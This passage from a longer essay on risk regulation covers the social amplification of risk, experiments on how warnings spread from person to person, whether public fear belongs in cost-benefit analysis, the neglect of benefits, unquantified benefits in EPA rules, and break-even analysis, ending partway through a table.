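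The term "social amplification" is slightly confusing because it covers the weakening of a signal, or attenuation, as well as the strengthening. Heavy coverage, even when accurate, tends to strengthen a signal because it keeps people's attention on the hazard and reminds them of past accidents. Drama and frightening images have the same effect, as do public arguments between experts, which make people doubt that anyone understands the danger.

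People also ask what an event implies about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause much more if people take it as a sign that the operators are not in control. That can be reasonable, since even a near miss is evidence about how well a plant is run.

People then act on what they believe, and their actions have secondary effects. Shoppers avoid a product, insurers charge more, and legislators pass new rules. A polluted place can acquire a stigma that keeps people away. Others react to these effects, so the damage can spread to other firms and countries. When Switzerland recalled its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French producers of the same cheese expected to gain, but worldwide consumption fell by more than 25%, regardless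 of who had made the cheese.

Ripple effects can increase the physical danger. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania released so little radiation that it was unlikely to kill anyone. Afterwards, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues note that shutting down and restarting are the riskiest stages of operation.

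Attenuation is harder to notice than amplification, because nobody protests or stops buying anything. The examples in 1988 were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, potent carcinogens sometimes present in peanut butter. All were well documented, but the public took little interest in them. Attenuation leads to harm that neglected precautions would have prevented. Some attenuation is necessary, however, because nobody could get through a day while attending to every hazard.

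### Direct and secondary harm at Goiânia

In September 1987, two men took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, and sold it to a scrapyard. The part contained caesium-137, a radioactive powder that glowed blue in the dark, and people shared the powder with family and friends. No one identified it for about two weeks. Four people died and about 20 needed hospital treatment. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on 249, or one in 450.

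The secondary harm affected people who had never been near the caesium. John Petterson, who studied the aftermath, reported that the wholesale value of farm produce from the surrounding state of Goiás fell by about half, although nobody found contamination in it. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, and strangers threw stones at cars with Goiás number plates. Of the first 60,000 people checked, about 5,000 had rashes, vomiting or diarrhoea, which can be symptoms of radiation sickness, but none of them carried any caesium.

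Suppose that farmers in Goiás normally sold $20 million of produce a week and lost half of those sales for eight weeks. They would lose $80 million in sales, twice the $40 million that an American agency would count for four deaths at $10 million each. But this overstates the loss to the country, because shoppers still had to eat and so farmers in other states sold more. The loss to Brazil would be the food that rotted, plus whatever shoppers lost by paying more or buying worse food.

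Some of the fear was reasonable. Caesium had been spreading unnoticed, and nobody could see who carried it, so it made sense to queue for a test. Refusing a hotel room to anyone from a city of a million people is much harder to defend.

### How the framework differs from a cascade

An availability cascade can be one part of social amplification. Kuran and Sunstein's theory covers how people persuade or pressure each other. Kasperson and colleagues also consider what institutions do to information before the public hears it, and what happens afterwards to sales, property values and trust. They treat attenuation as part of the same process and do not assume that the public is mistaken. They suggest that a strong public reaction sometimes corrects an overly narrow technical assessment.

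The framework is less precise as a result. Sunstein complained that it was too much a collection of factors and didn't clearly explain how amplification happens. The complaint is fair, and Kasperson and colleagues had largely conceded it, since they offered a framework to guide research and left open whether it could ever yield predictions. Sunstein proposed to fill the gap with cascades and group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. If most members of a group already fear pesticides, most arguments they hear will be against pesticides, and those who want the others' approval will lean the same way. A complacent group becomes more complacent for the same reasons.

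### Messages passed from person to person

Some psychologists have studied amplification by having people pass information along a chain, as in the game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles on triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, from the first page of Google's results. They then discussed triclosan with the second person for as long as they liked, the second person talked to the third, and so on.

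Most of the information disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next stage, and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also diverged, with one coming to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

Warnings survived better than reassurances. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves to the share of the original number of statements that remained at each position *p* in the chain:

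negative statements remaining = *p*^(−0.62)

positive statements remaining = *p*^(−0.96)

By the tenth person, these curves leave about 24% of the negative statements but only 11% of the positive ones.

People also altered the message to suit their own opinions. Those more worried about triclosan tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those less worried tended to do the reverse, though the correlation was modest. Listeners then moved towards the message they heard. In the model that Moussaïd and colleagues built from these results,

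new concern = old concern + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old concern),

where concern runs from 0 to 1 and the negative share leaves out neutral statements. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.58. In simulations of longer chains, a balanced message usually became alarming among people who started out worried and reassuring among people who started out calm. Even a message that contradicted the group's opinion could end up reinforcing it. The same habit of retelling can therefore produce either amplification or attenuation.

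The experiment is weaker evidence that conversation in general makes people more afraid. Its participants were already fairly worried about chemicals, and the articles were far from balanced. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) used the same articles and classed 36% of the statements as negative and only 9% as positive. Someone summarising them faithfully might well keep the warnings and leave out the exceptions.

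Popovic and colleagues also found that stress can dampen amplification. They had about half of the participants give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of interviewers before showing them the articles. Those participants' concern about triclosan then rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 points for the others, and their messages were less negative. But the stress had nothing to do with triclosan, and fear of the hazard itself might have the opposite effect.

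Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, started from more balanced material, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements on each topic. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half on nuclear energy and half on food additives, and had them write messages instead of talking. Of the non-neutral statements people wrote, 74% were negative for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that negativity grows faster for dreaded hazards, but they found no significant difference when they compared the two trends directly, so the evidence for that conclusion is weak.

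They also tested a remedy by splitting each chain in two after the fifth person. In one branch the sixth person read only the fifth person's message, while in the other the sixth person also read the original articles. The rate of distortion was 20% with the articles and 61% without them, but the articles did not significantly reduce the negative share. With only seven chains on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It also tested information that arrived with an alarming message, not before it. People who said they already knew more about the topic changed their opinions less, which suggests that earlier information might work better.

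In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, people in a network could send each other "safe" or "danger" signals before a possible disaster. The safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a similar experiment with several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds.

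### Later reviews and social media

In 2003 Kasperson, Slovic and two colleagues reviewed fifteen years of research on the framework. They described a study of 128 hazard events in which press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical damage. The number of people exposed to a hazard affected public concern more than the number injured or killed did. This is some evidence against the idea that the media and the public react almost at random, though striking exceptions are still possible. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, thought low-level radiation was especially likely to cause strong concern about risks that experts consider minor.

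The 1988 framework distinguished the news media from informal networks of friends, neighbours and colleagues. Social media blurs that distinction, because one person can add a comment to a news story and send it to thousands of strangers. Kasperson and three co-authors revisited the framework in 2022, partly to account for this change. Jagiello and Hills cite a report that Twitter posts about Ebola rose from 100 to 6,000 a minute after doctors diagnosed the first case in the United States, and soon included false claims that it spread through air, water and food.

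The chain experiments apply only partly to social media. People in the chains had to retell what they had learned, whereas a social media user can forward an article without changing a word. That removes one source of distortion, but users still choose which articles to forward.

### Amplified compared with what?

Saying that the public has amplified a risk seems to imply a true level of risk to measure from. In practice that level is usually an expert's estimate, so critics worried that public concern would count as exaggeration under the framework. Kasperson and colleagues rejected this reading, writing that there is no "true" risk that society then distorts.

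Defenders of the framework can instead compare each signal with the one before it. Moussaïd and colleagues did this with messages about triclosan, dividing the number of negative statements a speaker passed on by the number in the message the speaker had received. A result above 1 means amplification and a result below 1 means attenuation, so researchers can measure both without knowing how dangerous triclosan is.

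This reply makes the word "amplified" usable, but it does not help a regulator judge whether the public's response is out of proportion to the danger. Kasperson and colleagues also depart from it when they warn that attenuation can lead people to underestimate serious hazards. That warning and Sunstein's first premise, that people make predictable errors about risk, both depend on there being a true level of risk that people can get wrong.

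A more modest position is to use the best available estimate of physical harm as the reference point and accept that it may be wrong. Kasperson and colleagues give an example of public concern shaping such an estimate. In 1984, when people were anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, the EPA assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide mainly as a contaminant of food and water. The EPA knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but the public heard little about that.

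### Is mistaken fear a cost?

It is hard to say whether cost-benefit analysis should count the secondary effects of a risk, such as public fear. Suppose a contaminant in a town's water will kill one of its 100,000 residents. A rule that required removing the contaminant would cost $30 million, and preventing one death is worth $10 million, so the rule would fail a cost-benefit test. But the residents are frightened, and each would pay $250 to be rid of the anxiety, or $25 million in total. If the rule ended their anxiety, its benefits would be $35 million and it would pass.

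Cost-benefit analysis should arguably count the anxiety because it is supposed to include whatever people would pay to avoid. Whether or not the danger is real, anxiety is unpleasant, and farmers lose income when frightened buyers avoid their crops. The argument is strongest for rules that prevent frightening accidents. A rule requiring clinics to secure old radiotherapy machines would prevent both deaths and the panic that follows an accident like the one at Goiânia. Governments have only a limited ability to calm that panic once it starts.

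An analyst who counts the residents' anxiety must separate it from the deaths they wrongly expect. If the residents wrongly believe that the contaminant will kill one in 1,000 of them, they might each pay $10,000 to remove it, or $1 billion altogether. Using that figure would credit the rule with preventing 100 deaths when it prevents one. The $25 million, by contrast, values anxiety that the residents actually feel. In practice, a frightened person answering a survey would struggle to separate the two amounts.

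The alternative is to inform people. Sunstein argues that policy should usually follow the actual risk, and that governments should respond to "people's values, not to their errors". Suppose an information campaign would cost $2 million and relieve half of the town's anxiety.

| Option | Cost | Value of deaths prevented | Value of anxiety relieved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the contaminant | $30 million | $10 million | $25 million | $5 million |
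| Inform the residents | $2 million | none | $12.5 million | $10.5 million |

The campaign is the better choice if it relieves more than 28% of the anxiety. The rule has to relieve 80% to break even, and it might relieve less, because a new rule can convince people that the danger was serious. So even an analyst who counts fear in full doesn't have to recommend regulation.

Counting fear also creates bad incentives. Anyone who wanted a rule could make it look more worthwhile by frightening people. And because few people are afraid of radon, preventing a death from radon would count for less than preventing one from a hazard that many people fear. Money would move towards hazards that already get plenty of attention, the pattern Sunstein wants cost-benefit analysis to correct.

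Informing the public may not reduce its concern about a risk. In Jagiello and Hills's experiment, balanced articles did not clearly make people's messages less negative. Sunstein himself reports that discussing a small risk can increase people's concern even when most of the discussion is reassuring. He also describes Slovic's study of 45 imaginary news events about nuclear power, in which bad news reduced people's trust far more than good news increased it. Slovic therefore wants to give the public a real share in decisions. Sunstein doubts that this would help if people keep their mistaken beliefs when they take part, but he accepts that regulation needs public confidence even when people's distrust is not fully rational.

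If cost-benefit analysis counts mistaken fear, Sunstein's third premise, that the analysis corrects errors, is only partly true. The analysis still corrects the estimate of expected deaths, but the public's mistake becomes a reason for the rule. If governments leave fear out and rely on informing the public, the mistake no longer affects the analysis, but people may stay frightened and keep demanding the rule. A sensible compromise is to report fear and its economic effects on a separate line, give the total with and without them, and include an information campaign among the options. The townspeople could then see that the case for removing the contaminant depends on their anxiety, and officials would have to consider cheaper ways to relieve it.

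## Neglected benefits

People can neglect the benefits of a risky activity or the benefits of a rule that restricts it. Growers used Alar because it kept apples on the tree longer, and shoppers probably got cheaper fruit as a result. A ban would take away some of these benefits, but it would also prevent cancers. Sunstein worries that a frightened public overlooks the benefits of the activity, which leads to too much regulation. His critics worry about too little regulation, because they think analysts overlook the benefits of a rule when they can't put a price on them. Both could be right, in which case cost-benefit analysis would correct the public's error but leave out some benefits of regulation.

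### Dangers on-screen, benefits off-screen

In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein argues that when people think about a hazard, the dangers are often "on-screen" and the benefits "off-screen". Someone who reads that a pesticide causes tumours in mice thinks about tumours, not about the price of vegetables. Sunstein finds it odd that people so rarely describe an activity as both very dangerous and very beneficial, since many activities, such as driving and major surgery, are both.

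He relied on Alhakami and Slovic's *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (1994), which found that people who judged an activity high in risk tended to judge it low in benefit, and the reverse. The pattern held on two measures and was linked to people's overall opinion of the activity. Those who liked it tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad to them. This would explain why people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. If people do rely on this feeling, the pattern should be stronger when they are in a hurry, because consulting a feeling is much quicker than weighing the pros and cons.

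To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. For each activity, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. (A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relation, and 0 would mean none.) The average correlation was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, it was −0.71 with the time limit and slightly positive without it.

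The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for only five of the 23 activities, which is not surprising with so few students. If haste does cause much of the pattern, regulators could avoid part of it by taking more time, without pricing anything. But some of it remains even without haste. When the researchers instead compared each student's ratings across the activities, leaving out the two most extreme, the unhurried students still had an average correlation of −0.33.

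In a second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each one, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any. But only half of the ratings that a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction. When one did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

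*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in the rating that the text did not discuss.

| What people read | What the affect heuristic predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Perceived benefit falls | Fell by 1.01 points |
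| The risk is low | Perceived benefit rises | Rose by 0.74 points |
| The benefit is high | Perceived risk falls | Fell by 0.62 points |
| The benefit is low | Perceived risk rises | Did not rise (down 0.14) |

The last result counts against the affect heuristic, or at least a simple version of it. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not stir much feeling, or that people know that useless things are seldom very dangerous. They also point out that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings caused the changes. Sunstein's argument depends only on the effect in the first row, where people who learn about a danger also come to see less benefit, whether or not feelings caused it. That effect was the largest of the four, and it means that a scare can make an activity look less useful when its usefulness hasn't changed.

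### Loss aversion

Sunstein attributes part of the neglect to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person weighs losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. On a simplified version of their theory, such a person would refuse a coin toss that pays $200 for heads and costs $100 for tails, because

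0.5 × $200 − 2.25 × 0.5 × $100 = −$12.50.

People usually measure gains and losses from what they have now, so a new risk feels like a loss and the benefits that come with it feel like gains. Suppose a new food preservative would prevent ten deaths a year from food poisoning and cause five from cancer. It would save five lives a year on balance, but a public that weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains would count the five cancer deaths as 11.25 and reject it.

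Suppose instead that the preservative has been in use for decades and someone proposes a ban. The ban would save five lives and lose ten, and the public would give those ten a weight of 22.5. The public would oppose the ban for the same reason it opposed the preservative. Its view would depend on whether the preservative is already in use, which is hard to defend when the number of deaths is the same in both cases. An analyst who compares the two death tolls would favour the preservative either way.

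Loss aversion can lead people to discount the benefits of new activities, but it makes them protective of familiar ones, so it can't explain public hostility to a pesticide that farmers have used for forty years. Psychologists also disagree about how general loss aversion is, especially when the stakes are small.

### Rules that create other risks

Some of the benefits that people overlook are health benefits. A health-health trade-off arises when a rule reduces one health risk and increases another. Kuran and Sunstein described such a trade-off when they argued that the security measures after the TWA crash might cause deaths on the roads.

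Suppose a new security rule would prevent three deaths a year on planes, but longer queues and higher fares persuade some travellers to drive. Airlines carry 100 million passengers a year on trips of 500 miles, 2% of them switch to cars, and one person dies for every 200 million miles that people travel by car. Then

extra miles by car = 100 million × 2% × 500 = 1 billion

extra road deaths = 1 billion ÷ 200 million = 5.

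The rule would cause two more deaths than it prevented. If fewer than 1.2% of travellers switched, it would save lives on balance. Officials have to estimate the share who will switch before they issue the rule, and a small error could reverse the result.

The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that baggage screening after the attacks of September 2001 cut the number of air passengers by about 6%. They calculated that the resulting switch to driving caused about 129 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. The figure depends on how many of the people who stopped flying drove instead of staying at home. Nobody can identify the people who died because of the switch, so the public was unlikely to notice such deaths without an analyst to look for them.

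Health-health trade-offs are one of the best arguments for listing and quantifying the effects of a rule. Weighing them doesn't require anyone to price a life, because there are deaths on both sides. But analysts should look for favourable side effects as carefully as harmful ones. A power plant that has to remove mercury from its smoke will usually remove other pollutants as well. If an analyst counts the deaths a rule accidentally causes but not those it accidentally prevents, the analysis will be biased against regulation.

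### When low perceived benefit is not a mistake

The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit doesn't prove that people neglect benefits, because some activities really are dangerous and not very useful. In the Australian experiment, students without a time limit rated cigarettes 6.33 out of 7 for risk and 1.79 for benefit, and solar power 1.55 for risk and 6.21 for benefit. Few experts would object to either pair of ratings. Finucane and colleagues reply that actual risk and benefit should generally rise together, since governments would ban anything that was both dangerous and useless. They did not test this, and cigarettes are an obvious exception.

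People may also combine risk and benefit when researchers ask them to rate each separately. A person who calls vaccines low in risk may mean that their risks are small compared with those of the disease they prevent. Finucane and colleagues accept that this could explain the 1994 results. They argue that it can't easily explain their own second experiment, because each text gave people new information about only risk or only benefit. But someone who learns that nuclear power is safer than they thought could reasonably conclude that it does society more good overall.

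Low ratings can also reflect a judgement about who receives the benefit. Suppose a factory saves $2 million a year by using a cheap solvent that does $1 million of harm to its neighbours, for a net gain of $1 million. A neighbour who says that using the solvent has no benefit may know how much the factory saves and mean that none of the money comes to her. The legal article *Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2018) defends her position, arguing that a business's saving of $2 can never justify $1 of harm to someone who receives no compensation. That is too strict as a general rule, since nearly every useful activity imposes some small risk on strangers. But it is a claim about fairness, so telling the neighbour how much the factory saves would not refute it.

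The experiments offer some evidence that people really do neglect benefits. When the Oregon students read about the benefits of the three technologies, they raised their ratings of those benefits about half the time and lowered them 16% of the time. If they had already taken all the benefits into account, a few sentences about oil imports or economic growth should have made little difference. But the texts were one-sided, so they might have persuaded even well-informed readers. A better test would be to give people balanced figures on the benefits and on who receives them, then ask whether they still wanted the rule. If they did, Sunstein would need a reason other than neglect to call them mistaken.

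### The benefits that analysts cannot price

A regulation's benefits may be neglected simply because analysts lack the data to price them. To price the benefit of cutting a pollutant, an analyst needs evidence that the pollutant harms people, an estimate of how the harm varies with the dose, an estimate of how many people receive each dose, and a money value for the illness. If any of these is missing, the benefit has no dollar figure and is left out of the total, which has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Costs tend to have fewer gaps, because a company can ask suppliers what a filter costs.

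*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden 2019) examines how often cost-benefit analyses leave out important benefits. Amy Sinden, a law professor at Temple University, studied the analyses that EPA prepared for 45 major rules between 2002 and 2015. She chose EPA because other agencies and governments regard it as a leader in the field. In 36 of the 45 analyses (80%), EPA left out benefits that it described as "important", "significant", "substantial" or similar. In nine of those 36, it hedged the description with words such as "potentially". EPA could not price any benefits in three of the 45 analyses, and it did not claim in any of them to have priced everything that mattered.

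When EPA left a benefit unpriced, it blamed missing data, missing methods, or a shortage of time and money, which it mentioned in over two-thirds of the analyses. It never said that a benefit was impossible to price in principle. Philosophers who object to pricing lives and wildlife are therefore addressing a different problem from the one that stopped EPA. Sinden also cites Masur and Posner's *Unquantified Benefits* (2016), which studied 106 analyses by various federal agencies and found that only two of the analyses fully quantified both costs and benefits.

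Sinden's count shows how often EPA thought it had left out something important, but not how much the missing benefits were worth. An agency defending a rule has a reason to call the rule's unmeasured benefits significant. Still, some individual omissions are striking. Sunstein himself found that EPA's analysis of a limit on arsenic in drinking water quantified the effect on only two of the seven kinds of cancer associated with arsenic. And in 13 of the 15 air pollution rules aimed specifically at toxic pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, EPA put no monetary value on the benefit of reducing those pollutants.

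Missing data also complicate the example of leaded petrol, one of Sunstein's two cases in which analysis led to stronger regulation. Sinden points out that researchers could measure the harm to children so well only because the phase-out was already under way, which let them see what happened as the lead declined. Requiring a quantified analysis before any regulation can therefore prolong the neglect of a hazard. If EPA had needed one before it took its first steps in the 1970s, it might never have collected the evidence that supported the much stricter limit of 1985.

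### Fine particles and the 2026 change

EPA's air pollution rules have usually passed the cost-benefit test because they reduce fine particles, specks of soot and other matter small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Researchers have studied how these particles affect death rates for decades, so analysts can put a dollar value on reducing them. Of the 33 analyses of air pollution rules in Sinden's sample, 15 put a dollar value only on the benefits of reducing particles, and in four others those benefits made up at least 99% of the total value. Most of these rules were aimed at something other than particles.

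The best-known example is a 2011 rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The only benefit of reducing mercury that EPA priced was the higher IQ of children whose mothers ate recreationally caught freshwater fish, which it valued at $4 million to $6 million a year. The rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, far more than this benefit. But the equipment that removed mercury also removed fine particles, which brought the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

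In its January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. If the agency had followed that policy in the years Sinden studied, the 15 analyses that priced only particles would have shown no priced benefits, and the other four would have lost nearly all of theirs.

EPA's complaint about false precision has some merit. The estimates depend on assumptions about how harmful particles are at low concentrations, and a single dollar figure can hide that. But the agency could show its uncertainty with a range, as it did for the mercury rule. Even the bottom of that range was almost four times the rule's cost. Readers learn more about the likely benefit from a wide range than from no figure at all.

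### Numbers beside words

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that good practice already deals with unpriced effects. In its circular, OMB warns that net benefits can be misleading when important effects are left unpriced, and it tells agencies to describe those effects alongside the total. Some agencies write the total as, for example, "$200 million + B", where B stands for the benefits they could not price. Officials can then give B whatever weight they think it deserves.

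This reply assumes that people can fairly weigh an effect described in words against one expressed in numbers. Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios, Sendhil Mullainathan and Katherine Milkman tested that assumption in *Does Counting Change What Counts?* (2024), which reports 21 experiments on choices in business, public policy and shopping. Participants chose between two options, each better in one respect. For example, one employee might be more likely to earn promotion and the other more likely to stay with the company. The researchers randomly chose which quality to present as a number and which to present in words or a picture.

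When only one quality of the options was given as a number, people shifted towards the option that was better on that quality. Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". It also appeared in hiring tasks, in donations to charity and when participants' choices had financial consequences. The researchers attribute it partly to numbers being easier to compare. Most people can see at once that 80% is more than 65%, but they have to think about whether "very likely" is much better than "fairly likely".

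These experiments are relevant to the defenders' reply because participants saw both qualities, and the format alone changed what they chose. The effect on regulation could be smaller because officials, unlike the participants, have months to study a rule and staff to advise them. The bias can also favour more regulation. If an agency can count the attacks that a security measure would prevent but can only describe the loss of privacy, quantification fixation would favour the measure.

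The experiments suggest that agencies should quantify unpriced effects wherever they can. "Prevents 300 cases of kidney disease a year" is easier to compare with a cost than "has significant health benefits", even without a price per case. According to Sinden, Masur and Posner would go further and have agencies gather more data and, where that fails, make reasoned guesses based on staff experience. A guess would at least be included in the total, though it could be criticized for false precision, as EPA criticized its own estimates.

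### Whether officials use the list

The record only partly supports the defenders. Sinden found the "+ B" notation in only 13 of the 45 analyses, although EPA considered the missing benefits important in far more. In 15 analyses, the priced benefits were, or might have been, lower than the costs. Eight of those 15 also left out benefits that EPA called important, so they could not show whether the rule was worthwhile. EPA did a break-even analysis in only three of the eight, calculating how large the missing benefits would have to be for total benefits to equal costs.

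EPA nevertheless issued all 15 rules. Officials may have decided that the unpriced benefits made up the difference, as the defenders would hope. But a statute may have required some of the rules whatever the analysis showed, and officials may have paid little attention to the analysis of others. In *The Shaky Legal and Policy Foundations of Cost-Benefit Orthodoxy in Environmental Law*, Sinden favours that last explanation in general, calling the procedure "largely ineffectual and irrelevant" to the making of environmental rules.

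Sinden's sample also contains only rules that EPA finished, so it would miss any proposals that officials dropped because they couldn't price the benefits. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group to which she belongs, Sinden says that EPA staff are afraid to propose rules whose benefits they can't quantify. She may be right, but a count of finished rules can't confirm it. Her statement is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the analysis is irrelevant, unless the analysis does little to improve the rules that agencies write but still discourages them from writing some.

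More direct evidence comes from cases in which officials changed how they treated a benefit. In 2017 EPA reanalysed a wetlands protection rule that the Trump administration wanted to repeal. Sinden reports that the agency cut its estimate of the rule's benefits by 85% to 90% by treating as unquantifiable some benefits it had previously priced. The remaining priced benefits no longer exceeded the costs, which helped the case for repeal. The wetlands were worth as much as before, so the reclassification would have made no difference if officials gave unpriced benefits their full weight.

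Two administrations used the list for the mercury rule and reached opposite conclusions. In 2020 the Trump administration gave little weight to the reduction in fine particles, because the rule was not aimed at them. It compared the cost with the $4 million to $6 million benefit from reducing mercury and decided that the unpriced health benefits were not enough to make up the difference. It withdrew the finding that regulation was "appropriate and necessary" but left the emission limits in place. In 2023 the Biden administration gave much more weight to the unpriced harms, including heart disease, and restored the finding.

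Neither administration ignored the unpriced benefits, so the list did make officials say something about them, but it did little to constrain their decisions. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, suggests that combining priced and unpriced effects may be basically a value judgement for the president and the president's appointees. That is true of deciding how much a lost species matters, but much less so of whether mercury causes heart attacks and how many, which are questions of fact that officials had to answer with incomplete data.

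## Limited information and unknown probabilities

Officials often have to regulate with incomplete information. They may lack facts that are available, nobody may know the answer, or they may misjudge the facts they have. A homeowner who has never heard of radon lacks information, and an engineer who has to say how likely a reactor of a completely new design is to fail faces an unknown probability. Neither is biased, unlike a homeowner who has read how many people radon kills but ignores the figures because she can't picture a gas she can't see or smell.

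In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst can gather facts for people who lack them and correct the judgement of people who misuse them. When nobody has the facts, she may produce a precise figure that conceals how little anyone knows. Sunstein's first premise concerns errors of judgement, but some of his examples may only show missing information. The people who overestimated deaths from tornadoes, for instance, had never seen the death tolls. If people only lack the facts, publishing them might solve the problem for much less than a full analysis would cost.

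### When a study is worth its cost

Gathering facts takes money and time, so an agency has to decide whether to do it before issuing a rule. Suppose a rule on a chemical would cost $100 million, and there is a 40% chance that the chemical is harmful. The rule would prevent $300 million of harm if the chemical is harmful and would achieve nothing if it is not.

| Decision | Net benefit if harmful (40%) | Net benefit if harmless (60%) | Expected net benefit |
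|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the rule now | $200 million | −$100 million | $20 million |
| Never issue it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do a conclusive study, then decide | $200 million | 0 | $80 million, minus the cost of the study |

Without a study, the agency should issue the rule. But a conclusive study would save it from spending $100 million on a harmless chemical, so

value of the study = $80 million − $20 million = $60 million.

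If the study costs less than that, it should come before the rule, even though the rule already passes a cost-benefit test.

If the study had only an 80% chance of giving the right answer, whether or not the harm was real, it would be worth $32 million. It would be worth nothing if the possible harm were $3 billion, because even a reassuring result would leave a 1-in-7 chance of that harm, and the agency should regulate regardless of the result. Delay would also reduce the value of a conclusive study, from $60 million to $40 million if $50 million of the original $300 million of harm would occur before the study was finished. According to Legal Planet, analysis also uses staff and money that an agency could spend on other rules.

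Regulators sometimes lack facts that they could easily find. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) describes a 2013 rule on gluten-free labels. The Department of Health and Human Services could not fully quantify the benefits because it didn't know how much of the food eaten by people with coeliac disease carried such a label. It could have asked them, as it had asked consumers similar questions before. In another rule that year, the Department of Homeland Security let some visa applicants stay with their American relatives while they waited for a decision. It said it could not estimate how long such applicants had previously spent abroad, although it processed the applications itself.

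Such gaps are still common. In fiscal year 2023, OMB reviewed 30 major rules, excluding those that mainly transfer money, and 36.7% of them did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

### Knowledge that other people hold

Much of the information an agency needs is known only to people outside it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. For example, a factory foreman may know a cheap way to use less solvent that no official has thought of. If so, the agency will overestimate the cost of limiting the solvent, even if its arithmetic is correct.

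Sunstein accepts that this is a real difficulty, and writes in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies have to overcome this "knowledge problem" to do the analysis at all. He offers an answer in *Valuing Life*, which draws on his time as head of OIRA from 2009 to 2012. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he sees the office largely as an "information aggregator". It circulates proposed rules among government departments and makes sure agencies consider comments from businesses, local governments and the public. The reviewer wonders whether Hayek would have endorsed this approach or thought it quixotic.

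Sunstein's answer is incomplete. Consultation can give the agency facts it would have missed, but only from people who know about the proposal and reply. Many of them also have a stake in the result. According to the review, OIRA hears from businesses and others who resist rules more often than from public interest groups that favour them. Masur and Posner point out that industry cost figures tend to reflect current prices for equipment that may get cheaper once a rule creates demand for it.

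Hayek's argument is stronger against detailed rules than against cost-benefit analysis itself. A tax on the solvent would give the foreman a reason to use what he knows, and the agency wouldn't have to find out how each factory could cut back. But the agency would still have to estimate the harm to set the tax, and no market price measures the harm to the factory's neighbours.

### Break-even analysis

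Sometimes an agency knows roughly what a disaster would cost but not how much a rule would reduce its probability. In break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large the reduction would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost:

required reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the disaster.

If a rule costs $200 million a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $20 billion, the rule must cut the disaster's annual probability by at least one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, to justify its cost. If the probability is only 0.5% without the rule, the rule can't be worthwhile, because even eliminating the danger would save only $100 million a year on average.

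In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) collects many examples of American agencies using the method. The table lists two of them, both proposed rules against terrorism, alongside the invented case.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Loss from one disaster | Required cut in yearly probability | Same as preventing one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $200 million | $20 billion | 1 percentage point | 100 years |
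| Limits on sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in bombs | $95.5 million | $1.35 billion | 7.1 percentage points | 14.1 years |
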